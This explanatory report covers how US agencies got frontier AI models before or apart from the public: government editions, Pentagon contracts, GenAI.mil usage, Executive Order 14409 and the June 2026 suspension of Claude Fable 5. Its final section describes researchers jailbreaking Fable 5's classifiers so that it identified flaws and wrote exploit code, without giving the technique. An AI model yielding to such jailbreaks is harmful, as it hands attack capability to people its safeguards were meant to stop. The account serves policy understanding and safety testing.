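# Government-first and defense-only deployment of frontier AI models

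## What it means for a government to get a model first, or alone

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. In a government-first deployment, government agencies use the model before the public can. In a defense-only deployment, military or intelligence bodies use it and the public does not. The leading American models come from private companies that also sell to ordinary customers, so an agency that wants one must agree with the company on when it will get the model, which version it will get, and who else will have it.

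Most of the known cases are American. US agencies buy custom versions of commercial models, and in 2026 they began to receive some models before the public. A headline about a secret government AI may refer to a commercial chatbot on a military network, a two-week safety test by officials, or a model that only a spy agency can buy. These arrangements differ considerably in what the government gains and what everyone else goes without.

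### How a model reaches its users

Building a frontier model takes months, in stages that overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the usual order. Developers first gather and clean training data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, in response to its mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Much of the next stage, post-training, is fine-tuning, which means further training on narrower material, such as radiology images, or with rewards for the kind of answer the developer wants. Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied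 with the results, then build the model into a product with an interface, tools and filters.

A company can do all this without outsiders, but a government may already be involved. An agency can tell the developer what its staff need, and the developer can adapt the model to those needs, as Anthropic did with its Claude Gov models for US national security customers.

A developer's employees usually get a working model first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its public launch, and they think such periods have since become shorter. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. Some employees may also work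 with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public version's safety filters. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models may never be released outside the company. The period of internal use is the earliest a government could get a working model. An agency that gets it then has the model before any customer, and the public may not know that the model exists.

Developers test throughout, and they let some outsiders test too. In the United States the main official tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that officials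 can see how the model behaves with few or no restrictions. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Official testers may therefore see a less restricted model than any paying customer ever will, but only to evaluate it.

For some models, the next step is a limited release to chosen outsiders. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in stages to give people time to assess it, as the British defense think tank RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Organizations given access at this stage are called trusted partners. A government agency can be one of them, and it can also receive access before the others. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting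 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer to give the federal government access to the most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, an arrangement RUSI calls a "preview before the preview".

At general release, anyone, including a government agency, can sign up and pay for access, or download the model if the developer publishes its weights. The developer continues to collect users' complaints and performance data, and it corrects faults found in real use, often by further fine-tuning. Deployment feedback is what the developer learns in this way from people outside the company about the model's faults, misuse and value.

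### Same model, different permissions

Two versions of a model can differ in what they are able to do, or only in what the developer lets people do with them. Developers train many refusals into a model by fine-tuning, such as refusals to help with a cyberattack. Safeguards is the wider term for measures against misuse. It also covers measures outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect signs of misuse and block the answer. Without safeguards, a model answers more questions but has no more knowledge or skill.

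On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that redirect to a weaker model any requests they detect about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model, and in those sessions the two versions performed effectively alike. But in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, Fable made no progress with the classifiers on, though the testers did not try to get around them. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again announced one model in two versions, with the less restricted version open to organizations that apply and pass Anthropic's checks.

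The line between permissions and capability is clearer to an engineer than to a customer. A bank whose security team can buy only Fable has the same model as a Glasswing partner, but the team cannot use it to stage a trial attack on the bank's own systems. For the team, the capability is missing. For the developer, the public's daily use of the same underlying model can still reveal its general faults, though not those that appear only in the blocked subjects.

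Anthropic says its Claude Gov models "refuse less" with classified information, which is mostly a difference in permissions, and are better at certain languages and dialects, which is a difference in capability. Outsiders can't tell from either statement whether the underlying model was newer or stronger than the one on public sale.

### Classified networks and Impact Levels

Secret information belongs on a classified network, a government computer system with no connection to the public internet. Users there can't reach an AI company's ordinary website, so a model that handles secret information has to run on machines inside the network.

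The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, from the Pentagon's information systems agency (DISA), assigns Level 2 to information approved for public release, Levels 4 and 5 to controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 to information classified up to "secret", the middle of the three main US grades. DISA merged Levels 1 and 3 into their neighbors, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explained. Officials also speak of a Level 7, which the guide does not list. The German broadcaster DW described both Levels 6 and 7 as stopping at secret, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The second reading is more plausible, because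 a seventh level with the same ceiling as the sixth would have little purpose.

An Impact Level describes a network and the data on it, not the strength of the models running there. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks "for lawful operational use". Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named the companies but not the models, so readers could not tell whether soldiers would get newer models than the public had, the same ones, or older ones.

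### Two questions that sort the cases

People tend to confuse arrangements that differ in when agencies get a capability relative to the public, and in whether the public ever gets it. "Getting" a capability here means using it for real work, so officials who only measure it are not included.

| Arrangement | What it is | When do agencies get it? | Does the public get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government edition | A version of a commercial model that the developer adapts or hosts for agencies | Often after the public | Yes, at least the model underneath |
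| Pre-release testing | Access for officials so that they can measure a model's dangers before release | They do not; they only measure it | Yes, if the developer goes ahead with the release |
| Government-first deployment | Real use by agencies before the public can use the model | Before the public | Yes, later |
| Government-only deployment ("defense-only" when the users are military or intelligence bodies) | Real use by agencies of a model or capability that the public does not get | The public has no date to compare | No |

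Suppose an agency installs, on a secret network, a chatbot that the public has had for six months. The agency has a government edition of a model that the public got first and can still use. The case is less simple if the developer has fine-tuned the agency's copy to refuse less. The change might only stop the model from refusing when analysts paste in a secret document. But if it also allows help with hacking that no member of the public can get, that one capability is government-only, even though the model is old.

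If officials test a new model for two weeks before its launch, they are doing pre-release testing rather than government-first deployment. They get access before the public, but they use it to find out how dangerous the model is, not to do their agencies' daily work. Testing can still turn into use. An evaluator who checks whether a model can break into widely used software may find a working method of breaking in, which an intelligence agency could then use. Outsiders would have a hard time noticing this, especially when the testing happens in a classified environment.

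In the third case, an intelligence agency uses a new model for a year, and the developer never sells it. This is government-only deployment, and specifically defense-only. During that year, nobody can be sure of the answer to the second question, perhaps not even the developer, so outsiders can't tell a government-only model from a government-first model whose release is late. The answer may also differ for the model and for the capability. If the developer or a rival starts selling an equally capable model at the end of the year, the public gets the capability without ever getting that model, and the agency has in effect had a one-year lead.

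Real events can be harder to sort than these. In May 2026 Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was reportedly using Mythos while the public could not. If the report is right, the agency had the model ahead of the public but not alone, because the Glasswing partners had it too.

This raises two larger questions. The first is whether agencies may get AI capabilities before the public does, or instead of the public. The second is what people would no longer learn about a model if only agencies and vetted partners could use it, since fewer people would use it and for a narrower range of tasks.

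## Government editions and the 2025 Pentagon contracts

US agencies have so far bought mostly government editions of commercial models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google each released at least one. The Pentagon announced contracts with all four companies, worth up to $800 million in total, and put models from three of them on a portal open to about 3 million people. The details of these deals mostly suggest that, at least for unclassified work, the military does not have AI that the rest of the country lacks, although headlines tend to imply that it does.

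### What the developers changed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. The main change was that an agency could run the product inside its own Microsoft Azure cloud, so its staff did not have to send government data through the consumer website. In June, OpenAI folded ChatGPT Gov into a wider program, which it described in *Introducing OpenAI for Government* (2025). Federal, state and local governments could get its most capable models through ChatGPT Gov or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition it sells to companies. The program also included custom models for national security, "offered on a limited basis", and advance notice of upcoming products to help agencies plan, which few ordinary customers get. OpenAI did not describe any safety testing of the custom models.

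Anthropic made deeper changes to the model itself. It announced its Claude Gov models on June 6, 2025, and limited them to national security customers who work in classified environments. A person familiar with the product told the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW that the models could run at the top-secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Until then, government customers could get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic also sold to the public, through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic built Claude Gov from those customers' feedback. The models were meant to refuse less, handle certain languages better, understand intelligence and defense documents, and interpret cybersecurity data for analysts.

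The change in refusals makes sense for analysts who work with classified documents. On the public internet, a document marked secret is probably a leak, so a cautious model has some reason to decline to summarize it. When an analyst is cleared to read the document, the same refusal is a fault. Anthropic said Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the announcement gave no scores. A model trained to refuse less in one field ought to score differently on at least some refusal tests.

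xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed on July 14, 2025, with Grok for Government. Much of it was the public product under government terms: GovConWire's *Elon Musk's xAI Launches Grok For Government* lists the Grok 4 model and two commercial features, Deep Search and Tool Use. Every federal agency could buy it, according to a company statement quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. The company also said it would build custom models for national security and "critical science" and make them available in classified settings, with help from engineers who hold security clearances. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, pointed out that only a week earlier an update had caused Grok to produce racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler". She reported no safety testing of the government version, and xAI did not answer her request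 for comment.

Google's edition is called Gemini for Government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced it on August 21, 2025, as a discounted package of AI and cloud services. The Pentagon installed a copy that December for unclassified work at Impact Level 5. It can draw on documents and Google Search when it answers. The Pentagon and Google said in press releases, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), that the link to Google Search dramatically reduces hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The coverage gives no test results to support this claim.

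The newest edition is ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon launched on August 31, 2026. In its February announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI had promised a custom version for unclassified work that would run in government cloud systems. The Pentagon's data would stay there, and OpenAI would not use it to train its public or commercial models. Military users began with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are reusable assistants with standing instructions set by the user. The Pentagon said more features would come over time. OpenAI had also changed how it described the rules. In June 2025 it said that all of the Pentagon's uses must be consistent with its usage policies, but in February 2026 it described safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", close to the wording the Pentagon was then demanding from Anthropic.

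The testing that officials describe for ChatGPT Mil mostly concerns security. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defense official who took part in such tests. While the Pentagon agency DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways for attackers to get in or for the model to get out. These checks are serious, but they would not reveal whether the model gives bad advice about a supply contract.

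Outside the Pentagon, many officials use something even closer to the ordinary commercial product. In August 2025 GSA arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. That month it also announced a deal with Anthropic, which it advertised as Claude for all three branches of government for $1. GSA later offered Grok at 42 cents per organization. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. The companies presumably set these prices to gain users and later contracts, not immediate revenue.

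### Four contracts with a $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the best-known purchases. It gave OpenAI an award on June 16, 2025, and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explained the term using the example of planning a vacation. A chatbot can plan the itinerary and suggest hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with the traveler's credit card.

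OpenAI described prototypes for cyber defense and for administrative work, such as making it easier for service members and their families to get health care. The Pentagon's contract notice also covered "warfighting". Anthropic said it would develop working prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data, help anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data and feedback with the department. Of the contracts' stated aims, developing these fine-tuned prototypes comes closest to government-only deployment, because they might give the military a capability the public could not get, even if the underlying model were already on sale.

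All four awards were "other transaction agreements", contracts that let an agency try out new technology without following most of the usual purchasing rules. The ceiling on such an agreement is the most the agency may spend under it. The agency commits money only by obligating it, which means taking on a legal duty to pay. If the work disappoints or a rival does better, the agency can stop well short of the ceiling, and the company has no claim on the rest.

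On the day of the OpenAI award, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of the announced value. The amount obligated was still $2.0 million in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* (a contract database entry for the award, last modified on March 31, 2026). The award's potential value had risen by one dollar, and its end date was now a year later, in June 2027. The award thus resembled the big technology contracts that Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had contrasted it with, which have huge announced totals spread over many years and only a small part guaranteed.

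The other three awards began in the same way. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic, and its *HQ08832590013* lists the same sum for Google. The fourth entry, *HQ08832590015*, names a company called AIQ Phase LLC, almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed, since CDAO announced only four awards and the other three are accounted for. In total, the Pentagon had obligated just under $8 million of the $800 million. However, the entries for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they would not show any larger orders placed later. Only OpenAI's entry covers most of the first year.

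Nine months in, the Pentagon had committed $2 million under its "$200 million contract with OpenAI", with an option to spend more. The military also buys and uses AI through other routes. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes an order that US Cyber Command placed with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". The full $3.5 million was obligated, more than CDAO had committed to the company. CDAO also gave commands and headquarters staff access to several companies' models through an Army workspace that runs on software from Ask Sage. Other staff used models built into existing data systems such as Advana and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and operations. When a model is part of another company's product, the payment may well appear under that company's name, so adding up the awards to the four developers would understate what the Pentagon spends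 on their models.

### GenAI.mil and its 1.7 million users

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, with Gemini for Government as its only tool. Access requires a common access card, the department's standard identity card, according to *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, an article from AFLCMC, the Air Force center that helped set up the portal. At launch, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on workers' screens, and some of them had not heard of the project, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

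Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had only 80,000 AI users that December. By late April 2026 GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million active users, and by early July almost 1.7 million, as Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Growth then slowed. When the Department of War announced Grok's arrival on August 31, it still put the total at "over 1.7 million unique users", a little more than half of its personnel.

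These totals are better evidence of how many people have tried the portal than of how many depend on it. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", but the number of prompts does not fit that claim. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts since the launch, or about 44 each over roughly five months, which is about two a week. At one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would enter 57 million in 38 days. Average use may have risen since May, and agents may do some work that the prompt count leaves out, but daily use by half the department looks like an exaggeration.

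Some of the use was also not entirely voluntary, although Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called the growth "organic". One official told DefenseScoop in September that staff could not bring work to that official's office without running it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn. That may be good management, but requiring use makes the number of users a weaker sign of how useful they find the tools.

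Staff use the portal mainly for paperwork. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. The department credited Gemini with cutting the time to build a personnel database at Navy Recruiting Command from several years to three months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). Users had built more than 100,000 agents by late April.

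ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal on August 31, 2026. An official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing and editing, and wanted staff to be able to choose between them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use kept Claude off the portal. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat, and the Pentagon was looking for other tools for that.

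### Were these users ahead of the public?

Measuring a lead or lag requires a model's name and two dates, and the Pentagon and its suppliers have rarely given all three. In the table, "not named" means that the edition's announcements do not identify the underlying model.

| Model or edition | Public release | On GenAI.mil | On classified networks | Lag behind the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | Not disclosed | About 8 weeks |
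| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | April 27, 2026 | Not disclosed | A little over 4 months |
| ChatGPT Mil | Underlying model not named | August 31, 2026 | Other ChatGPT versions, not named, by September 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok for Government | Underlying model not named | August 31, 2026 | A Grok version, not named, by September 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Gov | Underlying model not named | Never | By June 6, 2025 | Unknown |

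Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, told Nextgov/FCW that GenAI.mil users were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers". Military users had already tried it in preview for several weeks, so their first access came sooner than that. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported the official announcement on April 27, which included the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. That model had been on public sale since December, so its lag was about twice as long.

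Eight weeks is probably close to the best case, since Dahut offered the figure as evidence of Google's speed. Google uses software to separate government users from others within its commercial cloud, while some competitors build physically separate data centers. According to Dahut, Google's approach lets it get official approval for its commercial software faster than those competitors can.

The other two suppliers took much longer to get onto the portal. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025, and *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations* (Chu, 2025) reported that staff might have Grok "as soon as early 2026". They got it more than eight months after the agreement. OpenAI announced its plans on February 9, 2026. On June 16, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported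 a launch date only weeks away, but ChatGPT Mil missed it by about eight weeks. Such a delay matters more in AI than in most office software because the leader changes often, "every month" and "maybe every week" according to Michael himself.

Much of the delay comes from the steps between a finished model and a working military service. The former defense official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW called the process "arduous". The department has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask for. It also needs an authority to operate, the formal approval required to run software on a government network. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said approval can take up to two years (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*) and that software and AI models risk being out of date by the time users get them.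 The Pentagon is trying out AI agents that would write some of the compliance documents.

Even a current model can be less useful on government systems than at home. In September 2026, an official with access to GenAI.mil, who pays for Claude privately, told DefenseScoop that they can do in 20 minutes at home "the amount of work that would take me four hours on government systems" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The difference came mostly from the platform. GenAI.mil had no API, which would let other programs call a model directly. It also could not work inside the official's email or let the official build agents.

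This is one anonymous person's estimate, and a twelvefold difference surely depends on the task. The remark about agents is also hard to reconcile with the 100,000 that other staff had built. Perhaps the official wanted agents that could act across several systems, or lacked the tool for building them. Still, the comparison is more informative than most of the Pentagon's success stories, which compare work done with AI to work done without it. The official compared the same person using AI in the military and as a private customer, and the private customer did better. Michael has said much the same in milder terms. He told an audience in June that the department's staff already knew from their private lives what AI could do, and that with the portal the department was "trying to catch up" to "what's basic in the commercial world".

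Government-first deployment has not happened on unclassified networks in any case with known dates. The military got public models after the public did, and at least this official had fewer ways to use them.

### What outsiders can't see on classified networks

Classified work may be different, but there is much less evidence about it. Michael calls the cloud for secret and top-secret work "bespoke" and "only usable by us". Someone has to install each new model there separately, which is a reason to expect a lag. But a developer could also deliver a custom model to one agency before releasing anything similar to the public.

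For some time, the Pentagon had fewer models to choose from on its classified systems than private customers, who could switch between Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in an afternoon. In its March 2026 lawsuit against the government, Anthropic said that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on those systems. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government largely agrees. Michael later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

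By September 2026 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work on Claude had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven users much preferred the "newer versions" of ChatGPT they had seen to Anthropic's model. He did not name the versions, so it is unclear whether they were newer than those on public sale or only newer than the Claude models they replaced. Michael had also led the move, so he was unlikely to report that users were disappointed.

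Press accounts can confuse the two kinds of network. Edwards, citing Defense One, wrote in July 2026 that GenAI.mil already hosted tools from OpenAI, SpaceX and other companies at Impact Levels 6 and 7. But ChatGPT was not added to the portal until the end of August, and then at Level 5. At the event Edwards was covering, Stanley described higher classification levels as still to come. Edwards's description fits the Pentagon's separate May 2026 agreements for classified networks much better.

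When Anthropic announced Claude Gov on June 6, 2025, agencies had "already deployed" it, but the announcement doesn't make clear which Claude model it was based on. Anthropic had started selling its Claude 4 models to the public two weeks earlier, on May 22. If Claude Gov was a version of Claude 4, some agencies could have had the newest model at about the same time as the public, or even before. If it was based on the Claude 3 models of March 2024, agencies were more than a year behind on general ability and ahead only in what Anthropic had added for them.

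The same gap also makes safety harder to judge. Outsiders who don't know which model is in use can't look up its published test results or tell how far fine-tuning on military data has changed its behavior. They know even less about OpenAI's custom national security models, which the company announced without describing their abilities, users or tests.

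## How Washington gained access ahead of the public in 2026

For ordinary office work, federal employees got commercial models weeks or months after everyone else. In 2026, however, the government got a few models before the public did, because they were unusually good at breaking into software. At least one spy agency was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview by April, about seven weeks before Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class. In June, the Commerce Department forced that public model offline three days after its release, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials and companies improvised most of these arrangements and gave conflicting accounts of how voluntary they were.

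### Who in government had Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also had access. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers got hold of a similar model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

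The announcement listed no federal agency as a user. Anthropic mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. Almost everything publicly known about the agencies' access therefore comes from reporters and their anonymous sources.

The evidence is strongest for the National Security Agency (NSA). *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, April 19, 2026) cites two sources who said the NSA was using the model, one of whom said use was spreading within the Defense Department. This was awkward for the department, which oversees the NSA and was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. British intelligence also had access, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

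Axios could not determine what the NSA was doing with the model. Other organizations mostly scanned their own systems for weaknesses, and the NSA may have done the same. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and a tool that finds flaws helps with both. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) pointed out that intelligence and military operators could use such models to speed up their own hacking.

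Civilian agencies had less access. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, was reportedly evaluating the model in April. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, did not have it, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported two days after the NSA story. Anthropic had only briefed CISA on the model's abilities. The Treasury was negotiating for access, as was National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on behalf of civilian agencies generally. The White House was considering giving federal agencies a version of the model, according to CDO Magazine's *White House Weighs Expanding Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Across Federal Agencies* (2026).

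On June 2 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 partners to the roughly 50 already in the program. CISA finally got full access probably in the second week of June. An official told Defense One that even then, Cairncross's office had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model.

If early access was meant to help defenders, CISA should have been among the first to get it. Instead it waited about two months, while dozens of companies and the NSA got access sooner. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by then, which may have slowed it down, though Axios could not confirm this was why. Anthropic had also chosen the original recipients itself, with no public procedure for agencies to request access.

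### What Section 3 of the June order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after weeks of infighting in the administration over how restrictive and how mandatory the new program should be. One dispute was over the length of the government's head start. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

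Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the program: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA's director. The text in the Federal Register has three clauses.

Clause (a) requires the officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon as appropriate. It is slightly unclear whether "determination" means the general threshold, the verdict on each model, or both.

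The NSA has the technical expertise for this job, since few organizations know more about hacking. But it is also a likely user of the models, and if it wants early access, it has some reason to set the threshold low. It also has a reason not to set it too low, because the program is voluntary and developers might stay out if the threshold covered too many of their products. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, helps design the program, but the NSA's director is not required to consult it on the determination.

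**Clause (b): early access.** This clause describes a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things:

- While a model is still in development, they can ask the government whether it counts as covered. They may well need to ask, because the tests are secret.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to appropriate rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and disclosure.
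- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners. News reports often got this wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, for example, described a review 30 days before public release. The actual wording puts the government first, trusted partners second and the public third, and sets no limit on how long the second stage may last. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 30, the public would get the model 60 days after the government did.

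The joint choice of partners is just as open-ended. Section 3 has no criteria for who qualifies, no appeal for excluded companies, and no rule for cases where the developer and the government disagree about including a company.

Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The White House repeated this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and contrasted the order with what it called the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

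The clause means that Section 3 creates no new licensing power. It does not remove any power that agencies already had, and Section 5 preserves departments' authority under existing law. The Commerce Department could already require licenses for exports of sensitive technology, and ten days later it required Anthropic to get one.

### Testing the model, or working with it?

The order does not specify what officials may do with a model during their 30 days. Clause (b) provides for "access", which covers both testing and use. Access is subject to "use" requirements, so the framework could limit officials to testing, but the order does not define those requirements.

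Other parts of the order suggest that officials expected to use the models. Under Section 2, CISA is to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The section also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Neither provision is tied by date to the 30-day window, so agencies might get the models for this work only later, along with everyone else on the partner list. Still, officials who have a duty to defend federal networks, and who have a powerful new flaw-finding model for a month, would have good reason to start using it.

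The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. That probably explains why the clause about "access" is loosely worded. Officials who see a model as a threat want to test it before release, those who see it as an asset want to use it, and the clause satisfies both.

The order also leaves open whether NSA employees must report unknown flaws that they find in widely used software during the 30 days. Section 3 does not require them to tell the clearinghouse or the software's maker, though other government policies may apply.

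### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday, June 9, a week after the order and almost two months before the framework was due. The company says it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. Without the framework, officials had no agreed way to give or refuse approval.

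On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but its researchers had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) for Fable 5. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

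Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited export control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted.

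Export law can treat the transfer of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The ban therefore covered foreign customers everywhere, including in allied countries, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The directive did not apply to Anthropic's older models, including Mythos Preview. The agencies and companies that already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it while the public lost access to Fable.

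### How serious was the jailbreak?

The two sides broadly agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two sides disagree about whether this mattered.

Anthropic disputed the technique's significance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

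Anthropic also distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behavior. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a user who got some of these through would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had got only into this margin. No one had found a universal jailbreak, although testers from Anthropic, the US government and elsewhere had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch.

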